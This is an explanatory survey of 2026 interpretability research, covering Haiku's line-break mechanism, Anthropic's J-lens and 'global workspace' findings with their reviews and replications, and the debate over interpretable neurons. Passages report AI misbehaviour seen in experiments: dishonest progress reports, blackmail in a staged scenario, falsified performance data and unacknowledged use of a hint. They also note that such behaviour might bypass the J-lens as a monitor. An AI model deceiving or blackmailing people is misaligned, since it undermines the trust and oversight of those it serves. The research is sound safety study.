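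Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ablating the six dimensions harmed predictions of line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. Substituting a different count near the end of a prompt changed whether Haiku started a new line. The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that would disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks where to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the break.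 Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction were mainly related to code. This supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than another successful edit would, because the inputs were ordinary text and the researchers had anticipated the error from their understanding of the mechanism.

The ten features and the curve describe the same representation, but the curve makes the computation much easier to follow. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of working with separate features a "complexity tax". To avoid it, they needed a lot of manual work and a variable they could measure exactly, which researchers rarely have for something like a refusal. Even for line breaks, they did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens.

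T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in five families of open models. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64% despite being much smaller than the largest GPT-2 model, so the ability depends on more than size. Probes could read the position in the line from most of the other models, and the average activations again formed a smooth curve. The signal was strongest somewhere between layers 3 and 18, whereas in Haiku it was already clear after layer 1.

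T-Tech used only probes for this part and did not test whether the models rely on the signal. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters so far on the line determines the number remaining, and the probe results don't show which of the two a model represents. Representing position therefore seems to be common, but the evidence for the rotating heads still comes only from Haiku.

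## The 2026 finding of a shared workspace in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that Claude models have a small set of internal representations, each tied to a word, which the models can report, hold in mind on request and reason with. Many different computations seem to share this structure, whereas an attribution graph explains one answer and Haiku's line-break mechanism does one specialised job. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

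### Turning an activation into a list of words

The method builds on an older tool, the logit lens, which compares a middle layer's residual stream with the stored token vectors, as the model does with the last layer's output. This works only if the middle layer represents words in the same directions as the last layer, which is roughly true late in the network but not earlier.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation step. Gurnee and colleagues measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. These derivatives form a matrix, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

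J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t.

They then multiply an activation by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here W_U is the model's unembedding, which contains the stored token vectors, norm rescales its input, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The middle layer stores "spider" in the first, but the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1), so the last step calculates the word's score from the second. For the middle-layer activation (3, 0), the logit lens therefore gives "spider" a score of 0. If raising the first number by 0.1 in the middle layer typically raises the second by 0.08 at the end, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of (0.08 / 0.1) × 3 = 2.4.

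The average matters because a representation has different effects in different prompts. Strengthening the representation of "spider" might promote "8" in a question about legs and "silk" in one about webs. Averaging across prompts largely cancels these effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider" at some point.

Another method, the tuned lens, also fits a translation for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. It tends to miss the intermediate steps. On a prompt that required Claude to think of Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 onwards (the paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many the model has), while the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of them than the tuned lens or the logit lens. Its lead over the logit lens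 was modest on two of the six sets, and Gurnee and colleagues write that the logit lens captures much of the same structure.

### What the J-space is

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights.

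Suppose three words have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If a combination may use only one word, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 1) is on none of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point on a ray, (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). If a combination may use two words, (3, 1) itself is in the J-space. The researchers acknowledge that the limit on the number of words is somewhat arbitrary. In Claude, the J-space component never explains more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

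The J-space is not a separate compartment of the network. In the LessWrong discussion of *A global workspace in language models*, one commenter objected that, as a linear space, it is just the whole residual stream, and that researchers already knew concepts have fairly consistent directions there. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper, replied that the new part is the detailed study of concepts that belong to the intermediate steps rather than to the input or output.

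### Swapping one silent word for another

Most of the experiments swap two words inside the model. The researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the directions are at right angles, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens listed "Soccer", and Claude said "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude said "Rugby". The result is unsurprising by itself, because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words.

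Other prompts required an intermediate step that Claude never states. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Attribution graphs had already revealed similar intermediate steps, such as Texas in getting from Dallas to Austin, but finding each step took a separate investigation.

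The researchers also checked whether any direction that encodes a concept would work equally well. They derived a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first experiment and roughly 10% to 15% in the second, which used 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Target among the top five words for the silently chosen item | Target answer ranked first after a silent step |
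|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The larger part of the vector has some effect on reasoning, but the last row shows that nearly all of that effect disappears when this part of the vector can't change the J-space further on.

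A shared representation should also serve several purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to three prompts. They also tried 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, each with four kinds of question. Only 76 put the intended answer first, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Swaps mostly failed where the original word had been weak in the J-space, so either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or it represents them in directions that don't match the number words.

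### What Claude can do without it

Some tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the J-lens listed the language about equally often in all the tasks, so a word can appear in the list without affecting what the model does.

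The researchers also returned to the problem of line width. When Claude only had to continue a text and wrap its lines correctly, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, though Claude never had to output one, and the swap changed the answer from F (for "forty") to S (for "sixty").

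In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. To avoid blocking the answer itself, they kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely output words. Claude remained fluent, and its scores for sentiment, grammatical acceptability, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero when they removed directions across the widest range of layers. Its performance on translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then store the intermediate results in the text.

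Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing word directions may directly harm Claude's ability to produce content words itself. Trivia, translation and sonnets require that ability, whereas in most of the tasks Claude could still do, the prompt contains the answer or a short list of options. The Spanish and line-width experiments are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because they keep the text the same and change only the task.

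The workspace idea also led to a new training method. If a model's silent reasoning uses words it could say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on reflective answers. They then tested it on cases where an agent had planted a fake software bug and had to report on its progress. Nobody asked it to reflect, but its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 and didn't affect the original model. On a second honesty test, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

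### What the lens misses

A J-lens list contains only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism or for many other words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some lists. In the first third of the network, the lens produces mostly noise, and they don't know whether those layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words or contain such content but the lens fails to read it.

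They also can't explain how a concept gets into the J-space or predict which tasks will need it. This limits the lens as a safety tool, because a harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, as line breaks do.

### Nanda's review and the argument from layers

Anthropic asked outside experts for commentaries and published them with the paper. The experts saw drafts, and some of their questions led to new experiments. Readers can therefore follow an exchange that usually stays private in scientific publishing. But Anthropic chose the experts, and two of them had helped develop the theory the paper applies to Claude.

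Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) separates four claims. The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results while they process a token. The methodological claim is that both lenses find this space and the J-lens does so better. Nanda accepts both claims. He is partly persuaded of the practical claim, that the J-lens is useful for work such as auditing models. In such work, he expects it to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He takes no strong position on the philosophical claim that this space is like the brain's global workspace.

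On the scientific claim, he considered whether the swaps might work without any intermediate step. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Claude might never identify the country. It might instead combine a general direction for Frenchness with another for capital cities to get "Paris". Swapping "France" for "China" would then work only because it replaces the Frenchness.

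On this account, "Paris" also contains Frenchness, so swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" should work about equally well at the same layers. If Claude instead identifies the country first and then looks up its capital, some layers should represent the country but not yet the capital. Swapping countries at those layers should change the answer, but swapping capitals should do little because later layers will still look up the capital of France. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This also counts against the simpler possibility that the directions for "France" and "Paris" merely overlap.

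A sum with two hidden steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, also impressed Nanda. The J-lens list for Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top first, then 42, and finally 49. Patching with vectors that the researchers derived without the J-lens pointed to the same layers.

Nanda is more sceptical of an experiment on blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They concluded that the model's recognition of the test had contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda points out that the edit may simply have stopped the model from writing such words, which would have changed the rest of its written reasoning.

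### Repeating the experiments on open models

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 prompts. He says that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are more mixed than that suggests:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
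| Intermediate words in another language | Replicated, including the swaps |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test was very strict |
| Facts with a silent intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for facts matters most because it is the opposite of what the argument from layers requires. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed them with harder questions. The replication supports the claim that the J-lens finds meaningful intermediate words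 outside Claude, but it gives much less support to the claim that Qwen reasons with them in the same way.

Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and the team also found that some meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the team steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The team picked this example by hand, and Nanda calls the new finding preliminary.

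Readers on LessWrong ran smaller tests. One split concept vectors for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and injected the parts separately. When this reader injected only the part outside the J-space, the model never named the concept, even though that part strongly raised the probability of the concept's token. This agrees with the results for Claude. Contrary to those results, another reader who tried the swap from Spanish to French sometimes got a continuation in French.

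A third test examined whether the J-lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had followed a hint in a question without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance, so the lens had no proven advantage over reading the text.

### A workspace or a by-product of training

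Some critics accept most of the results but don't think they require a workspace. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, argued in a comment that any network that must carry out several steps efficiently will reuse its representations, so the comparison with the brain adds no predictions. Gurnee and colleagues agree about the origin, suggesting that the J-space, which nobody designed, emerged in training because a common format is useful. Nanda had expected something like it for similar reasons. Calling the J-space a by-product of training therefore challenges the name "workspace" but not the finding.

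Hoel's own objection, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, is that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. As *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his argument, the researchers kept only those requirements for a workspace that naturally accompany the ability to report something. This criticism is fair for the sports experiment but less convincing for the line-width experiment, because the definition of the J-lens does not guarantee that Claude will wrap lines correctly with no count in the J-space and then use such a count to find a first letter.

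The same experiment is some evidence against another suggestion from the LessWrong discussion, that the J-lens mostly lists words the model may soon need to say. Numbers filled the list in the first-letter task, even though Claude didn't need to say any. The suggestion does fit some of the paper's more dramatic examples. While Claude was falsifying performance data, for instance, one of the listed words was "improved", which was the next word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, finds that it mixes a short-range signal with one for more persistent concepts, and proposes ways to separate them.

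### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Two of the invited reviewers were Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels in how Claude can report the contents of the J-space, use them for many purposes and do routine work without them.

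In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace abruptly or not at all, which is called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues' first draft also listed a similar effect among the things they had not demonstrated. They then gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with a blend of two countries' input vectors in the blank. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to have readable contents, the activation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This looks like ignition, but the whole activation switches abruptly, and the J-space does so only somewhat more sharply, so the switch is not specific to the supposed workspace.

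Capacity was another concern, because about 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the words these directions stand for overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any one layer. When it read a list of animals, the J-lens soon showed nearly all 80 of them, including those Claude hadn't read yet, so the words apparently represented the category together.

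Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from psychology, which partly answers the objection that the comparison adds no predictions. In one test, Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often. People also need conscious control to hold back an obvious answer.

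Another difference is that the brain keeps a thought active through feedback loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from first layer to last. Claude also has no body or lasting memory of its conversations, and Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self.

What the results imply about consciousness depends on the theory one accepts. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, in the same collection of commentaries, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability has produced. But they remain very uncertain whether the models have subjective experience, and they have some doubts about the workspace itself. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, although their paper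 uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

One result bears on how to interpret Claude's descriptions of its inner life. Removing part of the J-space made these descriptions flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of other people's feelings. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about anyone's experience.

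The J-space consists of words, whereas human thought also includes images. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because Claude can produce only words, and that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) decoded the internal states of two such models as pictures and as words. In SenseNova-U1, both kinds of readout revealed the object behind most of the questions. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the object appeared in the logit lens readout but not in the pictures.

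## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be understood

SAEs, transcoders and the J-lens all describe a network in units other than its neurons. Researchers adopted such units largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the best-known evidence was two examples from one image classifier. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped publish both examples argued that he and his colleagues had misread them.

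### Cats, cars and dogs in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined its neurons and found many that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

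The second example was a circuit in which one layer had a neuron for cars and the next seemed to spread its signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this saved space in the network. Suppose three neurons detect dogs' heads at three different angles. A dog activates one of them fully, giving (1, 0, 0), while a car activates all three at half strength, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A later neuron that adds the three numbers gets 1 for the dog and 1.5 for the car, so it can still detect cars without a dedicated car neuron in the layer before it. The researchers called this superposition, and the idea led to the toy models and sparse autoencoders of later years.

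If networks work this way, the features that share a neuron have nothing in common except that they rarely interfere with each other, so studying the neuron alone reveals very little.

### Cammarata's second reading

Nick Cammarata, who has since moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, gives a different explanation of each example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He objects that for the circuit to show superposition, a later neuron would have to recover the car, like the one that adds up the three numbers above, but "nothing reads that combination". He thinks the dog neurons were using a car feature as one of their ingredients. He adds that this is the only such circuit he has seen, and that he knows of no other in the literature.

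According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks the neuron in the other example responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This is less convincing by itself, because almost any two things have something in common. In the BERT experiment described earlier, annotators found a shared pattern in 82% of groups of sentences picked by random directions. A better test would be whether the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

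The retrained networks are stronger evidence. Cammarata trained InceptionV1 again at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he counts 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

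This is strong evidence against the claim that a small image network has to be tangled, but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, or about one per category, while a language model has no such short list of things to distinguish.

Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed its least readable neurons during training. They spread from detecting one thing to detecting an adjacent one, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Observing each step during training is better evidence of a connection than finding a link afterwards. But a chain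 with enough steps can connect almost anything, so the explanation needs some limit on how far a neuron may spread before it counts as detecting two unrelated things.

Cammarata presents all this as an informal essay and a working hypothesis, but the response was less cautious. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay, and a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

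### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata estimates in the essay that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The 90% figure is the most quoted in the essay, and it comes from preliminary audits.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In most recent language models, each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a second number u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

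activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. If g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so the activation's sign determines whether the stream moves along w or in the opposite direction.

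A neuron's two poles can therefore do different things, and counting them separately raises the score. A neuron that detects ships at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two clean poles, even though it has two unrelated functions. Even if every pole had at most one function, many neurons could still have two. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

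Cammarata contrasts the 90% with a 2023 result from a project he had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". The two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model whose neurons rarely have sizeable negative activations. One language model wrote a description of each neuron, another used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measured how well the predictions matched. A readable neuron with a poor description would fail this test. The Qwen figure is based on a judgement about how many jobs a neuron has, allowing for related offshoots. Newer models, better tools and an easier question could each explain part of the rise from 1.7% to 90%, but nobody has measured how much.

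The 90% also depends on how many weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's tool also listed apparently unrelated uses of this neuron. But the tool analyzed only the preceding text, and the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller samples he examined more closely, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. He kept a single number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too much.

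### Goodfire's own tests

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a starting loss of 2, that would typically lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6%, a small drop given how many neurons were removed. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. This makes it more reasonable to ignore weak activations when deciding what a neuron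 does.

They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and how later parts of the model used them, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by use rather than by topic is reasonable, but it changes the question, because two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model processes them the same way. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic even by this definition.

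Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, but that is a fairly easy test. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the incorrect description "US states" would score almost as well as the right one, because few random passages mention any state. Passages about other states, such as Utah, would make a more informative comparison.

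The second test was harder. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its activations with simulated ones that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 of those could be reversed, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation reversed about 5.8. The result applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

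Models also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard with a description that merely fitted a few examples, so this result is stronger evidence for the descriptions than the 95% figure.

All of this came from Goodfire, the company that had published the essay, and Cammarata was one of the paper's five authors. Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and customers are more likely to buy them if they think a model's parts can be understood. It also had an incentive in the other direction, because it had invested in parameter decomposition, which is less necessary if a network's own neurons already make good units. Still, Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside tests more important than usual.

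### More neurons in larger models

One outside group soon repeated the first test on other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) used the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning every token goes through the whole MLP layer instead of a few experts.

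In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
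| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The same data can therefore support the claims that larger models are sparser and that they are harder to follow. The second matters more to someone trying to explain one prediction, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions per token, though a program could search them.

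Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also excludes the neurons in the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate this shared expert. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the share that Goodfire had kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%, which is still about one and a half times 7.8%.

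Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. If it sends an expert only tokens of one kind, every neuron in that expert will look selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model Goodfire used may be different because its router depends much less on which token it is handling, but inneratom-ai has not run this check on it.

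The post's title overstates its findings. The post measures how many neurons a model needs, while Cammarata's main claim is about what each neuron does. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and every one could still have a clear description. The group plans to test the 90% claim in a separate labelling study.

The choice of text also limits all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers want to understand models mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so results on familiar text are of limited use. The post recommends tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Explanations of neurons that are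 easy to describe on ordinary documents might not meet this standard.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes, whereas most studies of polysemanticity look at the texts that make it fire. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, uses the fact that a neuron's contribution is always the same vector, apart from its sign and size. They used the J-lens to read which words that vector promotes.

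One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" on two prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Its activations are negative in both cases, so the useful vector is −w. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap, who are not at Goodfire, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The result is striking, but it answers a narrower question than Cammarata's. A neuron can promote "John" for many unrelated reasons, and a full explanation would have to cover each of them. The J-lens also detects only concepts that a single token can express, so it may miss part of what a neuron contributes, such as a signal that affects where a later attention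 head attends.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that a vector's meaning might change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that models seem to spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still interpret them.

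Work that predated Cammarata's essay had already suggested that neurons could be used to trace circuits, though the essay made a much bigger claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which grew out of work that the research organisation Transluce released in November 2025, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs. Tracing a behaviour through neurons therefore doesn't require many more parts than tracing it through an SAE's dictionary entries, and there is no second network whose errors could hide part of the computation.

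### Clean neurons do not rule out superposition

Cammarata's argument concerns both polysemantic neurons and superposition, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can have several meanings without superposition. In the simplest, a layer with two neurons stores two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and rotating the coordinates separates the features perfectly.

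Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained language model without much spare capacity probably uses superposition, storing features in overlapping directions, in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The stream has more need of compression because every layer shares it. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 MLP layers has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Linsefors argues that with superposition in both places, interference between features would cause too much noise, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons. The argument is mostly theoretical, but it would explain how single neurons can look fairly interpretable in a model that uses superposition elsewhere.

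That possibility matters because neurons communicate through the stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. A neuron for Paris writes (1, 0) to it and a neuron for chess writes (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron for France reads the first number and fires when it exceeds 0.7. The connection from Paris to France has strength 1, as it should. Chess also connects to France, with strength 0.6, but only because the two vectors overlap. Chess alone never makes the France neuron fire, since 0.6 is below the threshold. Someone who read the weights would still conclude that the model uses chess as evidence for France, even though all three neurons are labeled correctly.

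Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or even harm it. They trained a one-layer transformer to examine these connections in detail. Anthropic's researchers had previously found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. Turner and colleagues, who wrote two months before Cammarata's essay, also assume that neurons are polysemantic, but their argument about connections doesn't depend on that, because even a perfect set of readable parts would leave the problem of interference weights.

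### The objections from Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Three well-known researchers thought that the public had made too much of the essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to Media Monitor. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Before the dispute, his team had already moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to work on practical safety problems, as Nanda, Lewis Smith and others explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Readable neurons would help more directly with reverse-engineering than with those safety problems, so it is unsurprising that he saw less reason to change his mind.

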